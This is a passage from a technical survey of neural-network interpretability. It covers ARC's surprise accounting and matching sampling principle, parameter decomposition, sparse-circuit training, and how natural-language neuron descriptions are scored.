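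All the errors are near-ties of this kind. If we plot these pairs on a plane, they fill two thin wedges along the line $a=b$. ARC drew its test numbers from a normal distribution, for which every direction from the origin is equally likely. The error rate is therefore the fraction of a full turn that the wedges cover, about 1 in $2\pi\times2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Unlike the description "it finds the second-largest number", the explanation also identifies the pairs on which the network fails.

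ARC counts the surprise as follows.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Whether $r$ or $s$ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That $r$ and $s$ agree to one part in $2^{11}$ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The estimate of the error rate is almost exact, so no surprise remains. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, because training probably had to make $r$ and $s$ nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

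The total of 40 bits is less exact than it looks, because each count depends on a reference class, the set of alternatives we imagine could have occurred. Counting ten bits for ten signs assumes that each sign was equally likely to be positive or negative. But swapping the two neurons gives a network that works equally well with a different arrangement of signs. If we count both arrangements as successes, the signs carry nine bits and the total is 39. The 22 bits depend on how far apart we would expect $r$ and $s$ to be in an untrained network. If they were usually within 10% of each other, agreement to 0.05% would be much less surprising. The count for the circuit also depends on a reference class, since it assumes that the gates are independent and equally likely to be AND or OR.

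The amount of optimisation that training applied is even less certain. If it was 40 bits, roughly one random set of weights in a trillion would do as well as the trained ones, but ARC did not measure this proportion. The size of the weights file is an upper limit, but at 32 bits per weight it is 320 bits, which is too high to help much. These doubts hardly matter for a network this small, because the explanation is convincing without the count, but they would matter more for a network that nobody could check by other means.

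### Networks with 32 and 432 weights

ARC's analysis of the ten-weight network checks the regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a deeper network the same method would soon produce more bits of surprise than the weights file contains. The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, and takes three numbers as input. For this one, ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number of checks. ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which is 98.5%, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, and used the analysis to hand-build a version that is 99.99% accurate.

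The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right on 95.3% of lists. ARC has put substantial effort into it without fully understanding it. It did work out what five of the neurons do, approximately:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest one (or 0, if all of them are negative).
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that record, or 0 if it doesn't.
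- Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest.
- Neuron 6 does the same as neuron 7, but leaves out the number just before the latest.
- Neuron 1 also does the same, but leaves out the number two places before the latest.

For a list that begins 2, 5, 3, 4, their activations would be:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
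| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 outputs 1 because the maximum is 1 above the latest number. Neuron 6 leaves out the 3 and also outputs 1, but neuron 1 leaves out the 5 and outputs 0. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. A network with a neuron like this for every position would therefore have the information it needs. ARC built one by hand, with 22 neurons that compute all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima, and it is 99% accurate.

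This looks like a good explanation, but ARC calls it incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The matching can't be one-to-one, since the hand-built network has six more neurons. ARC also left out the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. Based on the hand-built network, we would expect the trained network to get 1% of lists wrong, but it gets 4.7% wrong. The leave-one-out maxima are probably part of what the trained network computes, but they don't account for most of its mistakes.

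ARC published the network in January 2026 with a challenge to estimate its accuracy mechanistically, as efficiently as sampling does. Nobody seems to have met the challenge yet. The most advanced attempt is Martin Keane's post on the forum LessWrong. Keane found that the network is right every time if all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero, and that almost any ablation badly hurts its accuracy. Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step on these simplified lists. Once we know that, each step is a matrix multiplication, and several steps combine into a single matrix. This could explain how the network succeeds. But the network never fails on the simplified lists, so we can't learn from them how often it fails on ordinary ones, where the eight smaller numbers presumably cause its errors.

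### The matching sampling principle

ARC has recently focused less on surprise and more on the error of an estimate for a given amount of computation, because sampling provides a clear standard for comparison. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists and counting the right answers typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. The challenge is to get as close with the same amount of computation by deduction instead of sampling. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to its weights to change the accuracy noticeably.

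The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is possible for every network, given a suitable explanation. ARC first states a simple version. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\pi$ be an explanation no longer than some fixed multiple of the weights. An estimator $G$ receives both, along with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation, such that for every tolerance

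$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

Here $\mathbb E_x$ is the average over random inputs and $\mathrm{Var}_x$ is the variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs of the network. The estimator may take about as long as those runs, and it has to be mechanistic.

This version has a loophole. The explanation could consist of the single figure "95.3%", which the estimator would then repeat. ARC's solution is to give the network a second input $c$, which acts as a question, and to choose it at random after fixing the explanation. The condition becomes

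$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

For the 432-weight network, $c$ could be the first five numbers in a list and $x$ the other five. The explanation would then have to help predict how often the network is right on lists with a given beginning, for beginnings its author never saw. If $c$ has 100 bits, it has $2^{100}$ possible values, and a table with an answer for each would be far longer than the explanation is allowed to be. The estimator only has to do well on average over these values, because some networks can run $c$ as a program, and ARC thinks it would be too much to expect good estimates for the worst possible program.

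Even this version can accept an explanation that doesn't identify the algorithm. The clock and pizza networks can both do modular addition without error, so the explanation "this network is always right" would be enough to answer every question about the accuracy of either one. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true, so the principle seems to allow this, unless we decide that repeating such a claim isn't mechanistic. Surprise accounting is stricter, because claiming that the network never fails leaves the whole coincidence unexplained. The verifiers for compact proofs are stricter in another way, since a false explanation can only weaken their guarantees, whereas a false $\pi$ can make an estimate wrong.

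ARC believes the principle because, in its view, a deviation too large to be chance must have a cause that an explanation can point out. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates share an input. For example, the circuit $(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$, where $\wedge$ means "and", outputs 1 on one eighth of inputs. Treating the two brackets as independent gives $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$, and pointing out the shared $x_2$ corrects the estimate.

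Another possibility is that only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no further reason. Once an explanation identifies those ten bits, the estimator can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. If there is time to run only 512, it should treat the rest as 50/50, and its error will be somewhat smaller than that of sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only that deduction can *match* sampling in general. It expects deduction to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

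The weakest part of the principle is the word "mechanistic". ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) confirms that it still has none. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, to a correlation between two neurons, and to any complicated object built from the network. A rougher test is whether a method avoids random sampling, though ARC doesn't consider this entirely correct.

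These rules are clear for simple cases. In the circuit where ten bits matter, checking 512 combinations and treating the others as 50/50 is mechanistic, but assuming that the others resemble the first 512 is not. It is less clear how the rules apply to the explanation itself. In one version of the principle, a second algorithm builds $\pi$ by tracking the network's training, which uses samples. An estimator could then avoid sampling but still rely on an explanation derived from samples. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. At present that definition would be circular, because the principle uses the word "mechanistic" without defining it.

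### Results for wide random networks

The principle holds, on average, for one large class of networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights, made only of layers of ordinary neurons. Given the weights of one such network, the task is to estimate its average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

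Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with a description of how the inputs vary and works out layer by layer how the activations vary, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, which are statistics of increasing order. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

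For example, suppose the first layer computes $u=\max(0,x_1)$ and $v=\max(0,x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Then $u$ and $v$ each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so $u-v$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68. The next layer computes $\max(0,u-v)$. If we treat $u-v$ as normal, we estimate that the average output is 0.33. The true average is 0.28. The estimate is wrong because $u-v$ isn't normal; for example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. Tracking higher-order cumulants would reduce the error. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many inputs, so the sums are closer to normal and the higher-order corrections are smaller.

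For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to achieve a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ faster. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough $\varepsilon$, and neurons that apply a polynomial. Their experiments used the more usual neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method did better than sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation allowed, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

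The advantage was greater for rare events. If an output occurs once in 100 million inputs, a sample of a million will almost certainly miss it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that cumulant propagation sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30% with a similar amount of computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used the estimates in place of the usual loss to train one network to imitate another, but the results were no better than with ordinary training.

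A random network has no learned algorithm, so these estimates needed no explanation $\pi$. Because every network starts out random, ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC hopes to identify the important ones using an explanation that is updated throughout training. It has made partial progress on networks that have a single, very wide hidden layer and train only the output weights.

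Recurrent networks are also harder, even with random weights, because they use the same weights at every step, which makes unexpected structure far more likely. The *AlgZoo* networks that find the second-largest number are both trained and recurrent, so the method can't yet estimate the accuracy of the one with 432 weights, even though it works on networks with more than 300,000 random weights.

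## How long an explanation may be, and whether a person must understand it

At 32 bits per weight, the 432-weight *AlgZoo* network takes up 13,824 bits, the same as 1,728 characters of plain text. That would fit on one printed page, yet nobody fully understands the network. ARC doubts that the field is close to fully understanding the *AlgZoo* networks. It thinks that fully understanding networks with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

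A much longer description can still be clear. Suppose a network has memorised the birthdays of 10,000 people and does nothing else. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so even without the names the list needs about 85,000 bits, six times the size of the *AlgZoo* file. If the birthdays follow no pattern, the list can't be shortened. But anyone can read it and understand that the network looks up a name and returns the date.

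People who ask for a short explanation often want a readable one as well, perhaps because the weights file of a large network is neither short nor readable. Some measures, such as surprise accounting and compact proofs, favour short explanations whether or not a person can follow them.

### Why almost no large program has a short algorithm

Seiller makes shortness part of what it means to have an informative algorithm. The definition starts with a function $f$ that grows more slowly than $n$, so that $f(n)/n$ approaches zero. A program $P$ has an $f$-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm $A$ with

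$$\mathrm{size}(A)\le f(\mathrm{size}(P))$$

If $f(n)=\sqrt n$, for instance, an algorithm for a million-bit program must be at most 1,000 bits long to count as succinct. Seiller leaves the choice of $f$ open but shows that, for any such $f$, the proportion of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get longer.

The proof is a matter of counting, and it already works if we only ask for a description half as long as the program. There are $2^{1000}$ programs of 1,000 bits. The number of descriptions of at most 500 bits is

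$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{500}=2^{501}-1$$

If each description yields one program, fewer than one program in $2^{499}$ (about $10^{150}$) can have a description this short. Fewer than one in 500 can have a description that saves even ten bits, because there are fewer than $2^{991}$ descriptions of at most 990 bits.

Each description must yield one program, and Seiller's definition of an algorithm doesn't guarantee this. For example, a diagram could have a single arrow labelled "do the task". Any program can replace that arrow, so every program implements this tiny algorithm, and every large program would count as having a succinct one. Seiller mentions the missing requirement when connecting the definition to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A "fixed implementation procedure" must turn the algorithm into the program, as a compiler does. Without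 one, a description can look short because it leaves the whole task to an unexplained operation.

### Trained weights are not random

The counting argument concerns programs picked at random from all programs of a given length, and Seiller concludes only that "generic parameter configurations" should not be expected to have succinct algorithms. A trained network is not generic, because training searches for weights that do a task well, and those weights may be the ones with a short algorithm. Fewer than one 1,000-bit program in $10^{150}$ has a description half as long, but that still allows for around $10^{150}$ programs with such a description, far more than anyone will ever train.

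There is direct evidence that trained weights are far from random. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites a study in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%, which would be impossible with independent random numbers. But this doesn't establish that the network has a short algorithm, since 5% of a billion weights is still 50 million numbers, and a compressed weights file is no easier to read than the original. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not meaningfully understand the compressed versions.

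The counting argument also requires the description to reproduce every bit of the program, which is more than an explanation needs to do. The 16 neurons in the *AlgZoo* network could be put in any of about $2\times10^{13}$ orders without changing what the network computes, so about 44 bits of its file record an arbitrary choice that no explanation needs to mention.

A network can also have a simple algorithm in the everyday sense but fail Seiller's test. The birthday network just looks names up in a table, but the table makes up nearly all of the program and can't be shortened. The algorithm is therefore succinct if we treat the table as data, but not if we count it towards the algorithm's size. Language models have memorised many facts, so this choice could matter more for them than the choice of $f$.

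### What the length should measure

Some interpretability researchers think it is too early to worry about length or completeness, because nobody can yet say how a language model could talk. They compare themselves to a 17th-century scholar shown a modern car. The scholar needs a basic account of the combustion engine. A list of every plate and cable would not help much, and neither would an argument about how detailed the list should be. For a language model, the equivalent of the engine account would be a sketch of Python code that could talk and that a person could write by hand, without training anything.

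Such a sketch may not exist. A language model may be a huge collection of rules of thumb with no central principle. One guess is that even a model small enough to tell only simple children's stories would translate into tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. Asking for a sketch also raises the question of length again, since somebody has to decide how many lines it may have and how much worse than the original model it may talk. Still, a person can have a complete list of a model's parts and no idea of the principle it works by, and a rough account of that principle might be useful long before the list is finished.

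Another reply is that an explanation should shorten the trace, the record of every operation that the network performs on every input in its data, rather than the list of parts. A scholar who accepted that sparks ignite petrol and that burning petrol expands could follow a frame-by-frame record of the car and be convinced that it moves. The remaining problem would be to make the record short enough for one person to hold in mind. For a network, the accepted steps are additions and multiplications.

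The choice matters for the cubic proof about transformers that output the largest of four numbers. The proof is no improvement on the weights if we count parameters, but it is a very large improvement on the trace.

The weights and inputs determine the trace, so a file containing both already describes it completely, and in the usual sense of description length there may be little left to compress. The trace is a useful starting point only if we also count the work of getting from the description to a conclusion. By that standard, "try every rearrangement until one is in order" is a poor account of sorting, because although it is only one line long, it can take far too long to run on even twenty numbers. A lookup table also does badly, since each step is trivial but every input needs its own row. A good explanation covers many inputs with one argument, and this measure is more useful than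 a count of weights for understanding how a network behaves in general.

### The training code as an explanation

The shortest complete account of a network may be the code that trained it. Lillicrap and Kording argue that we should expect this for any network that does something complicated. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, where the rules left off any short list still matter a great deal. Knowledge of the everyday world is even less orderly. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no principle would let us derive these facts. Lillicrap and Kording therefore separate the parts of a network that people can communicate (the architecture, the measure of error and the learning rule) from the data, which people cannot communicate.

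The training code gives people a kind of understanding that the weights don't. Someone who knows the code can change the network's design, train it on another task, and often predict what will go wrong. The code can even be a clue to which algorithm the network learned. Zhong and colleagues found that a network with ordinary attention mostly used the clock method to add numbers, while one with constant attention used the pizza method.

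However, the training code usually doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. One of Huang and colleagues' copying transformers changed its algorithm during training while the code stayed the same, so we can't tell from the code which algorithm the network was using at a given point.

We could make the account exact by adding the random seed and the number of training steps. If a network with a million weights learned to sort lists made by a short program, a training script of a few kilobytes, run on the same hardware and software, would then reproduce all four megabytes of weights. The script is short, exact and executable, and a student could read it. But to find out whether the network sorts like bubble sort or merge sort, we would still have to run the training and examine the resulting network.

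This example also limits what we can infer from Kolmogorov complexity. The script is a very short description of the million weights, but it is not an algorithm that the network carries out. A short description of the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a succinct algorithm, although the converse holds if there is a fixed procedure for implementing the algorithm.

So the training code explains where the learned algorithm came from. That may be enough for a neuroscientist, and Lillicrap and Kording mainly recommend that neuroscientists study how brains learn instead of trying to interpret what they have learned. An auditor who has to judge one particular network needs more than the training code.

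### Explanations that no person reads

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that an explanation "could be as large as the neural net itself" and just as incomprehensible to people. It would be written in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to estimate, for instance, how often the network does something catastrophic. ARC wants an algorithm to understand the network fully, whereas it sees most interpretability research as aiming for partial understanding by humans.

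ARC still considers an explanation's length, but only as the upper limit in its matching sampling principle. It also hopes to find explanations in about the time it takes to train the network. That would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense if it avoids a catastrophe.

Seiller takes nearly the opposite position, that algorithms "are also intended to provide intelligible and communicable descriptions" of what programs do. Seiller's definition captures only part of this, because it tests for length but not intelligibility. An algorithm of 13,824 bits could be a succinct description of some enormous program and still be as hard to read as the *AlgZoo* network.

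The two positions concern different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the task is to estimate a number that somebody has already defined, such as an error rate, a person has to trust the estimator but needn't read the explanation it uses. Compact proofs already work like this, since nobody reads the millions of operations in each run of a verifier. But ARC's estimators lack a verifier's protection against false explanations, so if nobody can read the explanation, something else has to catch its mistakes. ARC's requirement that the estimates be accurate on randomly chosen questions might catch some of them.

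An unreadable explanation is also less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask. Gao and colleagues thought of testing long nested lists because they understood that their network averages its bracket marks. They could have used an estimator to find how often the network fails on such lists, but only if someone had already thought to ask about them. Perhaps an AI system could read the explanation and suggest the questions. Lillicrap and Kording considered the possibility that people will never understand some networks but more capable AI systems will.

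### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Two lines of research try to make explanations both shorter and easier to read. One takes an ordinary trained network and splits its weights into simpler parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, base their method on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best one. They write the network's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components,

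$$\theta=P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C$$

where each $P_c$ is itself a full set of weights, possibly spread over several layers. The components have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. To find them, the method estimates how much each component influences the output on a given input, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and adjusts the components until the output matches.

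Braun and colleagues tested this on three toy networks whose parts they already knew, and recovered the parts with small errors. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) had the same three aims but used a different procedure that was easier to scale. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a later version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

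They split 24 of the model's matrices into pieces that are each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its pieces can be written with 3,840 numbers. The model uses 9,972 of these pieces in total and needs 205 on average at each token.

This description is much shorter than the original matrices for an individual token, but the complete list of pieces may not be shorter. The smaller pieces have 1,536 numbers each and the larger ones 3,840, so all 9,972 together contain between 15 and 38 million, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. For an individual token, the description uses 205 pieces, which contain less than 3% as many numbers as the matrices.

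It reduces accuracy. The table shows the model's loss with different sets of pieces, and when the model had reached the same loss in its original training.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces needed for each token | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this compares well with an earlier method that recovered 10% after replacing a single layer of GPT-4, though the models are so different that the comparison is rough.

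Bushnaq and colleagues also have to rule out a familiar kind of cheating, in which the components are a lookup table. For every input, we could invent a separate component that gives the right output for that input and ignores the rest of the network. One more component, never needed for any input, would make them all sum to the original weights. Each input would then need only one component, so its description would be extremely short. Their method excludes this by requiring that the unneeded components make no difference in any combination, whether fully present, partly present or absent. The invented components would fail, because adding the one for a second input would normally disrupt the output for the first.

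Nobody can test every combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, so the researchers let an adversary search for harmful ones. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions don't change. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320, so some combinations completely change the output. The researchers want a decomposition to withstand more than this one does, though not every attack, since an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter.

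They also acknowledge that they may be shortening the wrong thing. Their method looks for a short description of the *weights* needed for an input, which they call a proxy for a short description of the *computation*. Their diagrams of the pieces show how strongly one piece influences another, but the diagrams alone aren't enough to calculate the model's output.

### Training networks to have small circuits

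Gao and colleagues trained networks to be simpler from the start, rather than splitting up a finished one. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest networks. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks. At the same performance, the circuits in sparse networks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense networks.

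These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a leading model. They spent about a day of a researcher's time understanding each of the three small circuits they studied by hand, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. The main parts of the circuit that closes strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the circuit that counts brackets have 283 such connections, and the parts they left out of their account have another 1,217. They thought that circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

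*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports even smaller circuits for single sentences. When a story says that hungry Jack "went looking for something to", the model continues with "eat", and the neurons responsible amount to a rule that a hungry character looking for something to do will eat. For 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons scored at least 0.95 on a measure of how well it reproduced the full model's behaviour, and the median size was 12 neurons. But a circuit that explains one sentence may explain little else, and giving every sentence its own circuit would make the full explanation very long.

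Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and later work gives a reason to be wary of that proxy. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated their main result on small story-writing models, then tested the pruning method on the nonsense task of continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn it. The ordinary version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning had in effect built a new mechanism from the model's parts by deleting the right nodes.

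Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on taking the opposite. Yet many of the pruned circuits, though small and readable, got nearly all of these sentences wrong, so they used a method that the model doesn't.

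The pressure to simplify can make other tools' explanations misleading too. Cross-layer transcoders replace a network's neurons with features that can each write directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy network that these transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, which gives the right outputs but hides the order of the steps.

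The pruning experiments replaced deleted activations with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average. In hindsight, their author thinks that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

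## What a natural-language description leaves out

In 2023 OpenAI published a short English description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. One description is "years, specifically four-digit years". Such a description is easy to read and far shorter than a weights file, but it can't be run as a program and covers only part of what a neuron does.

A neuron computes an activation $a(x)$ from the input $x$ and adds $a(x)\,d$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is a fixed list of output weights. The description "this neuron responds to years" gives a rough idea of when $a(x)$ is high but no information about $d$, so very different neurons fit it.

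| Open question | One neuron that fits | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens count as years? | Fires on 1959 but not on '99 | Fires on both |
| How strongly does it fire? | Equally on all years | Ten times as strongly on 1945 as on 1946 |
| What else makes it fire? | Nothing | Prices and page numbers |
| What does it do to later layers? | Makes a past-tense verb more likely | Makes a closing bracket more likely |
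| How does its effect combine with others? | Other neurons add to it | Another neuron cancels it |
| How often is the sentence wrong? | On one year in a thousand | On one year in five |

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives a similar example for the fourth question. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences.

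It can be unclear which inputs a natural-language description covers. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Similarly, "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1975. People normally resolve such ambiguity by asking the speaker what they meant, but a language model wrote these descriptions from a handful of examples, so there was no further intended meaning to ask about.

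### Counting the errors

Suppose a text has a million tokens, of which 1,000 are years, and the neuron fires on 800 of the years and on 3,000 other tokens.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other tokens | 3,000 | 996,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 3,800 | 996,200 | 1,000,000 |

If we treat "this neuron responds to years" as a prediction of when the neuron fires, its precision is 80%, because the neuron fires on 800 of the 1,000 tokens that the description covers. Its recall is only 21%, because years account for 800 of the 3,800 firings. The description and the neuron agree on 996,800 tokens, or 99.7%, but agreement is this high only because both years and firings are rare. The description "this neuron never fires" would agree with the neuron on 99.6% of tokens.

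People often judge a description by looking at the examples on which a neuron fires most strongly, but here that would hide both kinds of error. If the 500 strongest firings are all on years, the top 20 examples will all be years, and the description will seem perfect. The 3,000 firings on other tokens are too weak to make the list, and the 200 years on which the neuron doesn't fire can't appear on it. Yet the weak firings may matter a good deal to the rest of the network. If the neuron's activation averages 10 when it fires on years and 2 when it fires on other tokens, the other tokens still contribute 6,000 of its total activation of 14,000.

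### Having a language model act out the description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who did the OpenAI work, needed a way to score hundreds of thousands of descriptions without human judges. They had GPT-4 write each description and then had it predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The procedure, known as simulation scoring, goes as follows:

1. Run 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and take the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly.
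2. Set negative activations to zero, scale the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and have GPT-4 describe what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only this description and some new excerpts, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

Most neurons rarely fire, so a few random excerpts might contain no firings. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the usual test therefore combined five excerpts with very strong activations and five random ones.

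OpenAI reported that most descriptions scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, with a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, add that scores fell in later layers and larger models. In one layer, neurons averaged 0.147, but when OpenAI searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, the average rose to 0.718. This suggests that single neurons are often the wrong thing to describe. But the search adjusted each combination to raise its score, so a high score is weaker evidence for a combination than for a neuron that nobody had selected.

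The score depends on the simulator as well as the description. The word "years" doesn't specify whether '99 counts or how strongly the neuron should fire on 1945, so GPT-4 has to fill in those details. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gave GPT-4's descriptions of 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers. Jev's average score was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 on the same descriptions and excerpts. On a different set of 49 features, Jev scored 0.331 and a Llama model with eight billion weights scored 0.194. The descriptions did contribute something, since Jev's score on the 400 neurons fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions.

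Chen also looked for rules that could score well without any description. One rule predicts 1 for every token in the five strongest excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. It scored 0.227, higher than GPT-4, although it treats all the tokens in an excerpt alike. GPT-4 wasn't told which excerpts were the strongest, so it wasn't using this rule. But a simulator could get a score like GPT-4's just by recognising the right sort of passage, without identifying which words in it make the neuron fire.

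A newer test called fuzzing has a similar weakness. The scorer sees text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the stored tests Chen examined, the wrong examples had 3.6 marks on average and the right ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The one original scorer Chen could rerun did equally well after the counts were evened out, so it apparently hadn't relied on them, but nobody could have known this from the 83.8%.

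Simulators can also succeed because they already know the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would match the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, simulators matched it more than 70% of the time before seeing any explanation or example of its behaviour. They must have shared many of its mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both. Explanations raised the score only slightly for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern.

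Even with a fixed simulator, scores depend heavily on which excerpts are in the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders. For a small Pythia model, the random choice of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw of excerpts were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten in another. Rewording the descriptions changed the scores much less, which suggests that simulators respond to what a description means.

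### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the OpenAI descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. They then searched a large collection of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and checked whether those passages fit the description.

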